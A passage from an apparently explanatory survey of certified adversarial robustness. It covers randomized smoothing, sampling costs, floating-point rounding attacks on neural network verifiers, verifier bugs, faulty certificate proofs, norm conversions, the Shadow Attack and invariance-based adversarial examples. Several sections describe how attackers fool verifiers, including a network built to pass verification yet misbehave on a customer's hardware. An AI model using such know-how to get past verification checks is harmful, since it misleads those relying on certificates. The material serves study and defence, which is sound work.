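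An ℓ2 budget of 1 is still small for a photograph. A typical ImageNet input has 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can change one of them across its full range, or all of them by about 0.0026 each. The ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 mentioned earlier lets every number change by about twelve times as much, so a certified ℓ2 radius of 1 doesn't cover it.

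The best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues report is 74%, for a network that was trained on 300 million generated images and has no certificates.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are still hard to certify this way. Their standard attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have designed alternatives with bounded constants, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

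## Whether the certified function is the one that runs

The argument's last premise was that the function a method analysed is the function that runs. This can be false when the certificate describes a classifier built around the network, the computer rounds numbers that the proof treats as exact, or the proof is wrong.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for the methods in the previous section. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use any classifier f, usually a trained network, to define a second classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every number in x.

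Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Their Theorem 1 states that g's decision stays the same at every ℓ2 distance below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16.

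The proof considers the worst f consistent with the known probabilities. If there are two classes and an attacker moves the input by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ. Class A loses the most votes when the boundary between the classes is flat and δ points straight at it. A's share of the votes after the shift is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This limit equals R when pB = 1 − pA. Because no f does worse, the theorem holds for any architecture. Because f could have such a flat boundary, the two probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

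The theorem does not certify f on its own. Suppose the input is a single number and f returns A everywhere except between 0.9 and 1.1, where it returns B. At x = 0.8, f's own radius is 0.1. With σ = 0.5, about 15% of the noisy copies land in the B interval, so pA is about 0.85 and g has a certified radius of about 0.53. Running f but quoting g's certificate would overstate the radius by a factor of about five. At x = 1, f returns B but g returns A, because f returns A for about 84% of the noisy copies. Cullen and colleagues likewise note that smoothing turns the model into a new classifier and that the certificate applies to the new one.

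A related mismatch affected certificates for regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) reports that prominent recent methods guarantee that the smoothed model's output stays close to the original network's output, even though the smoothed model is the one in use. Re-centring those certificates on the smoothed output invalidates their proofs, so Zhang and Frank derive a new certificate centred on that output. If the original network's output has variance at most C under the noise, the smoothed output changes by less than t for any input within an ℓ2 distance of σ√(ln(1 + t²/C)). With σ = 0.5 and t² = C, that distance is about 0.42.

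### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from random samples. Their certification procedure has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the candidate, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit on pA that is too high with probability at most α. They used α = 0.001.
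4. If the limit is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies because the class that wins the first draw may lead partly by chance. Step 4 assumes all the remaining probability belongs to one other class, which can only make the radius smaller.

The number of samples has a large effect on the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, 99 votes out of 100 give a limit of about 0.911 and a radius of 0.67. The same share of votes from 100,000 samples gives a limit of 0.989 and a radius just under 1.15.

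If all n votes agree, the lower confidence limit on pA is α^(1/n), which is 0.99993 for 100,000 votes and α = 0.001. The certified radius therefore can't exceed about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same class and so has no decision boundary. A hundred times as many votes would raise this cap only to about 4.8σ.

More noise also raises the cap, but it makes the copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet:

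| σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

The third row appears to contain a mistake. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the certified radius is capped at about 1.9, so no image could reach 2. The 19% probably belongs to σ = 1. The scores date from 2019 and are a baseline, not the current record.

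The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately. It limits the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a radius larger than g's true one. Over 10,000 certificates, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false ones on average. If each certificate independently had a 0.001 chance of being false, the chance of at least one false certificate would be above 99.99%.

An operator who wants all 10,000 certificates to hold with 99.9% probability can set α to one in ten million for each. This lowers the cap on the certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

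Running g raises the same difficulty as certifying it, because a real system can only take a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues use a separate prediction procedure that returns a class or abstains, and the probability that it returns a class other than g's is at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

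An attacker can make the system abstain at a high rate on an input inside the certified ball. A change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote so close to an even split that a finite sample can't reliably identify the winning class, even though g's class is still the same. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps a clear lead.

### Faster estimates of the radius

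Cohen and colleagues certified an ImageNet image by running the network on 100,000 noisy copies of it, which took 110 seconds on a graphics processor. At that rate, 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the 100,000 runs with a single run of a second network, the surrogate, which is trained to predict from the unaltered input how the first network would classify the noisy copies.

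The surrogate can be overconfident, so it is calibrated once before deployment. Calibration compares the surrogate's top probability on each held-out input with a lower limit obtained by sampling, then sets a safety deduction large enough to cover nearly all the differences. If the surrogate predicts 0.99 and the deduction is 0.05, the radius with σ = 0.5 is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.94), or about 0.78, compared with 1.16 without the deduction.

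Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of that of sampling with a fixed number of copies. After about 100,000 queries, their method has saved as much computation as its training used.

RRISE is faster, but its guarantee is weaker. A sampled certificate holds with probability 99.9% for each input, including one that an attacker has chosen. The RRISE guarantee holds on average over inputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the calibration set, so the failures may be concentrated on particular inputs that an attacker can look for.

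RRISE also runs a different function from the one the theorem covers. It returns the surrogate's class, but the theorem guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's decision is constant in the ball. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and its class could change within that ball. The calibration no longer applies at an attacked input, so a positive radius doesn't show that the surrogate agrees with the smoothed classifier's vote. Methods that stop sampling early on easy inputs save less time than RRISE, but they still certify each input from its own votes.

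### Rounding errors inside the certified ball

Deterministic certificates have no failure probability, but most of their proofs assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round the result of each operation.

Rounding can overstate the radius even for a linear classifier. With margin x₁ − 2x₂, the ℓ2 radius at (0.6, 0.2) is 0.2/√5, or 0.0894427 to seven decimal places. A program that rounds to six places would report 0.089443. A change of length 0.0894429 is within the reported radius but can still change the decision.

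The attacks in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* search systematically for such inputs. They succeed against exact certificates for linear models and against the conservative radius that a well-known neural network verifier returns. The paper's weaker standard for success requires only that the length of the change, as computed by ordinary software, fall within the radius, so an error in measuring the length can help the attacker. The stronger standard requires the true length to fall within the radius. Fewer attacks met the stronger standard, but some still did, which the certificates should rule out.

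Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a complete verifier called MIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran them with five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. All five compute the same function on paper but round differently. The attack had three steps:

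1. Darken a robustly classified image until the verifier only just certifies it. Darkening it further, by a factor of less than one ten-millionth, makes the verifier withdraw the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the certified ball with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, staying inside the ball, until rounding errors push the margin below zero.

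They tried this on 32 images from each dataset with each implementation, 320 cases in all, and found a class-changing input in 82. Every implementation failed at least once. The most vulnerable was Winograd, a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors than the others, which failed on 7 of 32 MNIST images and 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 images. Many of the other attempts found no such input because the verifier ran out of time, so the count of 82 does not show how many certificates were safe.

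The attack works only on an image almost exactly at the limit of what the verifier will certify. Few natural images are that close, and errors of this size would not matter for an ordinary image with a comfortable margin. But an attacker who can submit any image can prepare one at the limit.

A loose verifier gives some accidental protection. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. This protection disappears if the attacker also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a unit that is always off in exact arithmetic, but by such a small margin that a rounding error can turn it on. CROWN certified the network, and all five implementations failed. Multiplying the network's scores by ten million made them look normal.

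In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differs from the robustness the verifier computes. Such attacks matter when a buyer uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

### Outward rounding and its limits

The standard repair is outward rounding. Whenever the verifier computes an interval, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. This usually reduces the radius only very slightly. In the linear example, the program would report 0.089442 instead of 0.089443. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* proposes a defence of this kind.

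An interval that contains the exact result may still exclude the result that a particular machine produces. Slides from Continental (2026), the car-parts company, illustrate this with a result from a 2025 machine-learning conference. The 64-bit format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of addition therefore affects the answer:

| Calculation | 64-bit result | Interval with outward rounding |
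|---|---|---|
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |

The exact answer is 2⁵³ + 2 in both rows, and both intervals contain it. But if the verifier adds in the first order and the deployed machine in the second, the machine's output falls outside the verifier's interval. Graphics processors often add in a different order from ordinary processors.

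Precision can have the same effect. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. A malicious designer could put this sum inside a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well on the verifier's machine and badly on the customer's.

Continental's researchers say they have built verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of operations. The slides list them under upcoming work, so for now this is only the developers' claim.

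Jia and Rinard assess several other repairs. One is to verify a budget of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999, but no theorem shows that this gap is wide enough. Another is to have the verifier use exact arithmetic with fractions, which would make it correct about the ideal network. But this is likely to be slow, and the deployed network would have to use exact arithmetic too. They knew of no deep learning library that supported this.

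Conservative solvers with outward rounding are more practical, but they must model the deployed implementation. Switching to Winograd convolution or to a chip with lower precision can invalidate the result. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations their guarantees cover.

Quantisation removes floating-point error completely by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that every exact result lies on a grid. If the grid spacing is 0.01 and the accumulated error is always below 0.005, rounding a computed value of 0.3712 to the nearest grid point gives the exact result, 0.37. Training such coarse networks to be accurate and robust is difficult, and researchers had studied that problem much less as of 2020.

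Rounding also complicates the rules of the annual verification competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct, because one tool could prove the original claim while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it.

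In 2026, the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the example didn't count as proof that a rival was wrong. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the organisers' run also rounds its numbers.

### Bugs in verifiers

A false certificate is hard to notice because a verifier's report that no class-changing input exists usually comes with nothing to check. When a verifier does report such an input, anyone can run the network on it to confirm that the class changes. In one benchmark of the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou certified every query that no participant could refute. The organisers later found these results unsound, because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

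In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) test verifiers on false claims of robustness. They train small networks to misclassify planted inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. Each planted input changes every input number by at least 98% of the maximum allowed, which places it near a corner of the ball. With 25 input numbers, the ball has over 33 million corners. The margin at the planted input is also very small, so gradient-based attacks get little guidance toward it.

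Zhou and colleagues kept only the planted inputs that survived two strong attacks, one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that certifies the ball around any of them has a bug.

Three well-known verifiers did so:

- **α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT** certified false claims about networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each patch of an image with its average. On one set of nine counterexamples, α,β-CROWN certified either all nine or six, depending on how it split the problem. NeuralSAT certified nine or three.
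- **The 2023 version of Marabou** certified 90% to 100% of the false claims about two small transformers and one network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspected the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remained unknown.

Zhou and colleagues traced the pooling bug to auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. The library computed bounds as if neighbouring patches never overlapped, so when they did, it gave wrong bounds without warning. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

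The two verifiers shared the faulty library, so their answers would have agreed. Agreement between tools is good evidence only if their code is independent. A tool's reputation doesn't guarantee correct answers either, since the fault affected α,β-CROWN, which finished first in the competition in both 2025 and 2026.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified no false claims, although neither could process the transformers. Passing is limited evidence, because a verifier that runs out of time also passes. The test networks are small, with at most 75 input numbers, so they won't trigger bugs that appear only at larger scale.

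The 2025 competition included a version of this benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues state openly that every claim in it is false. Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary queries to prevent developers from assuming that all the claims were false.

As another safeguard, ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs during verification and checks that the results fall within the bounds it has computed. A single result outside the bounds proves that the verifier is wrong. The check takes little computation, but it can miss a bound that is wrong only at inputs it didn't sample.

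### Certificates with faulty proofs

A certificate can be unsound even when the code is correct, because the mathematics behind it can be wrong. A cascading ensemble tries several certified networks in order and returns the decision of the first one that can certify its answer. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* shows that the usual certificate for such an ensemble is unsound, even though each network's own certificate is valid.

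Suppose, for example, that the input is a single number and the budget is 0.3. The first network outputs B when x is at least 1 and A otherwise, and the second always outputs A. At x = 1.2, the first network's radius is only 0.2, too small to certify its answer. The second network's output never changes, so the ensemble returns A with a certificate at 0.3. At x = 1.4, the first network's radius is 0.4, so the ensemble returns B, even though this input is only 0.2 from the first and inside its certified ball.

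In a cascade, the second network's certificate covers only that network's decision, not the choice of which network's output to return. A sound certificate would also have to show that the cascade doesn't switch to an earlier network that predicts a different class anywhere in the ball. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) attributes this unsoundness to the rule that combines the networks, so better verifiers for the individual networks wouldn't fix it.

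The second example of a faulty proof concerns flatness. Training minimises a network's loss, which measures how badly the network fits the correct labels. At a minimum, the average slope of the loss is zero, and the minimum is "flat" if the loss also curves gently there. A 2026 method used flatness to certify that the loss on an example would stay within a chosen tolerance for all input changes up to a small radius. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the certified radius can be wrong.

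The error is to assume that a zero average slope means a zero slope for each example. Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1, of which two have the label 1 and one has the label 0. The best fit gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The slopes for the three examples average to zero, but none of them is zero.

Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232. The published formula allows for an increase of only 0.000011, more than 210 times too small. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of about 0.03, although an input change of 0.01 already raises the loss by more than the tolerance.

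Opazo corrects the bound by restoring the missing slope to the formula. In the counterexample, the corrected formula gives a radius of about 0.00043, roughly a seventieth of the published one. This radius limits changes to the network's internal features, so finding a radius for the input also requires a Lipschitz constant for the layers that compute those features.

The problem also appears in trained networks. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 networks on 2,048 images each. For 24% of the network-image pairs, the loss could rise by more than the tolerance of 0.1 within the radius computed from curvature alone.

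These certificates bound the loss, not the decision. In the counterexample, the network chooses label 1 for every positive input, so the maximal safe radius at the input 1 is 1. The certified bound on the loss does not hold throughout the radius of 0.03, but no change of that size alters the decision.

### Proofs that another program can check

One way to guard against bugs in a verifier is to have it output, along with the answer "robust", a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

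In the running example, branch and bound proved that the decision at (0, 0) is constant within an ℓ∞ distance of 1.2 by splitting the problem into three cases. A written proof of this could list the cases and the inequalities to combine in each. The checker would confirm that the three cases cover every possibility and that each calculation is correct. It can calculate with exact fractions, and its check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases.

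This replaces trust in a large, heavily optimised program with trust in a small one. But the proof grows with the number of cases, and a hard query can require an enormous number. Zhou and colleagues note that the proof-producing verifiers developed so far, starting with work by Isac and colleagues in 2022, are tied to one particular verifier and can't test the results of most others.

Tobler and colleagues, whose work on unsound certifiers came up earlier, instead formally verified the certifier program itself. This avoids writing out a proof for every input, but the verification covers only that program.

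A checker would catch an error like the one in auto_LiRPA only if it derived the network's equations from the original file. If it accepted the verifier's translation of the pooling layer, it would confirm a correct proof about the wrong network. The checker would also miss the rounding errors that Jia and Rinard exploited unless its equations described the deployed machine's arithmetic.

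## What the distance measures and what it misses

Even a sound proof about the right network covers only the inputs within a stated distance of the original. People don't judge images or sentences by ℓp distance, so a change that doesn't affect the meaning can fall far outside the certified ball. A change that alters the correct answer can also fall inside it.

### Converting between distances

Suppose a certificate gives an ℓ2 radius of r for an input of d numbers, and an attacker can change each number by up to ε. The squares of the changes add up to at most dε², so the whole change has an ℓ2 length of at most √d·ε. The certificate therefore covers this attacker if ε is less than r/√d.

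The same reasoning works for any pair of distances. An ℓp radius of r covers ℓq budgets up to

r × min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))

where 1/∞ counts as zero. There are two cases:

- **q is at most p.** The ℓp length of a change is never more than its ℓq length, so the certificate covers the same number, r, in the new distance.
- **q is greater than p.** For a fixed ℓq length, the ℓp length is greatest when all d changes have the same size t. The ℓp length is then d^(1/p)·t and the ℓq length is d^(1/q)·t. Dividing r by the ratio of the two gives the rule.

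A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. The table shows how much of a certified radius remains after conversion for an image of this size.

| Certificate in | ℓ1 budget covered | ℓ2 budget covered | ℓ∞ budget covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, radius r | r | 0.018r | 0.00033r |
| ℓ2, radius r | r | r | 0.018r |
| ℓ∞, radius r | r | r | r |

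An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations of only up to about 0.009, or 2.3/255. Covering the common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74.

The last row makes ℓ∞ certificates look better than they are, because ℓ∞ radii are usually small. A certificate at 8/255 covers all ℓ2 changes only up to size 0.031. An attacker allowed an ℓ2 change of 0.5 can move a single input value by half its range.

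The rule gives a worst-case bound, so the true radius in the new distance may be larger. In the running example, the ℓ2 radius at (0, 2) is 0.707, and dividing by √2 gives 0.5, which is the exact ℓ∞ radius. At (1, 0), the ℓ2 radius is 0.5 and the rule gives 0.354, but the true ℓ∞ radius is also 0.5. For someone who needs an ℓ∞ guarantee, it is often better to certify in ℓ∞ directly.

### Counting only what the attacker controls

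If the attacker can change only k of the input's d numbers, the conversion factor is 1/√k instead of 1/√d, so the radius shrinks less.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies this to detectors that label network connections as normal or hostile. The detector writes a connection's measurements as text and passes them to a fine-tuned language model. The sender sets some of these measurements directly, such as packet sizes and the destination port, while others depend on how the server replies. In the three datasets, the sender directly controls 14, 25 and 27 measurements.

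Li uses randomised smoothing but adds noise only to the measurements the sender controls, so the certificate covers ℓ2 changes to those alone. An attacker who can move each of these measurements by 5% of its range can cover an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, on the dataset with 14 of them, and 0.25 on the dataset with 25. Between 55% and 100% of test connections in the two datasets were correctly classified and certified at the required radius.

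On the third dataset, certified accuracy was at most 24% with the standard training recipe. When Li increased the number of noisy training copies from two to four, it rose to 69% and 76% for the two language models tested.

Most of the improvement over ordinary smoothing came from training too. Restricting the noise raised certified accuracy by up to 72 percentage points, but the comparison model had been trained with noise on only the sender's measurements and then tested with noise on all measurements. The advantage on one dataset was 4 to 19 points over a model trained and tested with the same noise. Noise on a randomly chosen set of measurements gave results within 2 points on average. The choice of measurements matters less for the score than for what the certificate covers, since a proof about randomly chosen measurements does not protect the ones an attacker can set.

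The budgets are still small. Li used only 200 noisy copies per certificate because each copy requires a run of the language model. With σ = 0.25, 200 copies limit the radius to about 0.46. A budget of 15% on each of 14 measurements needs a radius of 0.56, so no connection could qualify at that noise level.

The distance also suits some of these measurements poorly. The sender controls several flags, which are yes-or-no markers in a packet's header. An attacker can easily flip one, but that moves the input by 1, and the largest median radius that Li reports is 0.96. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a flipped flag for at least half the connections. It also doesn't cover measurements that the sender can influence only indirectly, such as the average time between packets in both directions.

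### Ordinary changes that are far away

Photographs often change in ways that people ignore. The table gives the size of three such changes to a 32 by 32 colour image.

| Change | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a sharp vertical edge between black and white by one pixel | 9.8 | 1 |
| Brightening every number by 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Covering 5 by 5 pixels with a sticker | up to 8.7 | up to 1 |

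The edge has such a large effect because 32 pixels turn from white to black, and each contributes three numbers. Rotating an image by a few degrees moves all its edges at once. Neither an ℓ2 certificate at 0.5 nor an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers any of the three changes, so neither proves that the network keeps its decision under them, though it may well do so.

Cullen and colleagues warn that ℓp certificates are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift an image. Changes that attackers make to physical objects are also unlikely to stay within a small ℓp ball. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a traffic sign with an altered digit 3, which they list among signs that modern cars have misread.

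### Certificates for rotation, lighting and patches

One remedy is to measure each change in its own units, such as degrees of rotation or steps of brightness. The certificate then proves that the decision stays the same for every rotation up to, say, 10 degrees.

Brightness is the easy case because we can put an extra layer in front of the network that takes one number b and adds it to every number in the image. With the image fixed, b is the only input, so a verifier has one unknown instead of 3,072. In the running example, brightening (1, 0) by b gives (1 + b, b), where the score g is 1 − 2b. The decision stays A for every b strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.

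Contrast works in a similar way. Multiplying (0, 2) by 1 + c gives (0, 2 + 2c), and the decision stays A for every change in contrast of less than 50%. The altered input can then be almost 1 unit from the original, which is more than the ℓ2 radius of 0.707. A proof about one kind of change can cover greater distances than a ball because it only has to cover the inputs along a single line, not those in every direction.

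Rotation is harder because turned pixels no longer line up with the grid. Software has to blend neighbouring pixels, so each pixel's value depends on the angle in a complicated way. A verifier can split the range of angles into short intervals and find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take in each interval. Longer intervals take less computation but give looser bounds.

Patches need a different method, because a sticker can change a few pixels by any amount. Li mentions derandomised smoothing, which averages over parts of the image instead of adding noise. A simplified version cuts a 32 by 32 image into sixteen blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, has a network vote on each block separately, and returns the class with the most votes. A 5 by 5 sticker touches at most four blocks, so it can switch at most four votes from the winner to the runner-up. If the vote is 13 to 3, the worst result is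 9 to 7, and the decision holds wherever the sticker goes and whatever is printed on it. However, each vote is based on a small part of the image, which may not show enough to identify the object. A second sticker could also turn the 13 to 3 win into a 5 to 11 loss.

Certifying two kinds of change separately does not certify their combination. At (1, 0), the decision survives every brightness change of up to 0.3 and every contrast change of up to 30%. But if an attacker raises the contrast by 30% and then the brightness by 0.3, the input becomes (1.6, 0.3), where g is −0.2 and the decision is B. A designer can certify the two changes jointly, but has to think of each kind of change to include, and each one adds an unknown to the verification problem.

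These certificates also apply only to a formula that approximates the physical change. For example, turning a camera by 10 degrees brings new parts of the scene into view and may alter the light, effects that rotating the digital image does not reproduce.

### Smooth changes and spoofed certificates

*Breaking certified defenses* searches for changes that are large in ℓp distance but hard to notice. Its "Shadow Attack" raises the network's loss while penalising three things that make a change visible: abrupt differences in the change between neighbouring pixels, a large average change in any colour, and differences in the change between colours. The resulting change is mostly a soft pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a shadow falling across the picture.

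To get a certificate from a smoothed classifier, the attack must also make the network misclassify noisy copies of the altered image, so at each step it averages the loss over 400 such copies. In one example, the network classifies a black swan as a hook.

The table compares the average certified ℓ2 radius of the attacked images with that of natural images.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
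|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper's claim that attacked images have larger radii on average holds for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet their radii are clearly smaller at the two higher noise levels. To save time, the attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

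The attack also worked on networks trained with interval bounds to resist ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. On average, the smaller of these networks certified a wrong label for 33% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and a correct label for only 28% of the natural ones.

All the certificates are true. By the earlier inequality, the distance between an image and its altered version must be at least the sum of their two radii. For typical CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, that sum is 0.47 + 0.65 = 1.12. Although this is a large ℓ2 distance, changing every number in the image by six brightness steps out of 255 is enough to cover it. A smooth change of that size is faint, so the altered image can lie outside the certified ball and still look almost the same as the original.

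### When the correct answer changes inside the ball

Every guarantee of correctness so far depends on the true class staying the same throughout the ball. If the true class changes within the ball, a certificate proves that the network misclassifies at least one input there.

Suppose the true boundary in the running example is x₁ = 1.2, with class A to the left and class B to the right. The network's radius at (1, 0) is still 0.5, because the radius depends only on the network. The input (1.3, 0) lies 0.3 away, inside the safe ball, so the network classifies it as A, but the correct class is B. A perfect classifier would have a radius of only 0.2 at (1, 0), so the extra 0.3 in the network's radius reflects error rather than additional safety.

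Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. They exploit a network's failure to react to changes that should affect its decision, whereas the usual kind exploits oversensitivity to irrelevant changes.

They tested this on MNIST, where some networks have certificates at very large budgets. One earlier defence provably classifies at least 87% of test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. A change of that size can turn black into a fairly dark grey and white into a fairly light one. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust on two different digits.

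The experiment had these steps:

1. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within the budget.
2. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget.
3. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit.

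People were reliable on the unaltered images. All the labellers agreed on 98 out of 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The altered images often changed their minds:

| ℓ∞ budget | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers then ran the certified network on the images made at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time, which is consistent with its certificate, but it agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time.

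The 87% figure is therefore a correct measure of stability but not of accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy rests on the assumption that the label checked at the centre of each ball applies throughout the ball. No MNIST test score would reveal the problem, because the dataset contains tidy, centred digits and almost none of the ambiguous shapes between one digit and another.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest how a network can be so stable and still score well. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an image shows an 8, although it is a poor one in general. Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel don't make this clue unreliable. A network that relies on such clues can receive large certificates without having learned what an 8 looks like.

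### Does robustness make this worse?

Networks with defences did worse on these images than an undefended one. Of the program's images that had changed people's minds at a budget of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks at that budget agreed on none. The undefended network still did poorly, and it fails easily under ordinary attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against a range of budgets and found that agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but not enough to close the gap.

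This is strong evidence about MNIST at large perturbation budgets. For photographs, certified radii are usually too small to reach an image that truly belongs to another class. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that the nearest images of different classes were at least three times the usual budget apart.

That margin is limited, however. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which an ℓ∞ change of 16/255, twice the common budget, made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. In another study, changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. Some defences were designed for robustness at 32/255, which would require a network's decision to stay the same despite changes that people notice.

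Small objects are also a problem under ℓ2. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 distance of 19, yet random noise of the same ℓ2 size is almost invisible. A network must call the pineapple a goldfinch to be robust at that distance, and without that robustness the noise may change its answer. Certified ImageNet radii are far below 19, so the conflict is theoretical for now, but better certificates would bring it closer to practice.

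### Measuring distance between words

Text has no natural equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. Language software usually converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that related words get similar lists. A distance between embeddings then gives a distance between texts.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues define the radius in this space in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020). They choose which words the attacker can replace and keep the others fixed. The maximal safe radius is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the network changes its classification, measured over the chosen words.

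For text, the maximal safe radius can be bounded from both sides with methods also used for images. The upper bound comes from a tree search that replaces words with nearby ones and discards replacements that would break the grammar, such as a verb in place of a noun. The lower bound comes from linear bounding tools adapted to text. In one example, a reviewer's "strange" can safely become "odd" because "odd" lies within the lower bound. "Timeless" lies between the two bounds, so they don't settle whether it is a safe replacement.

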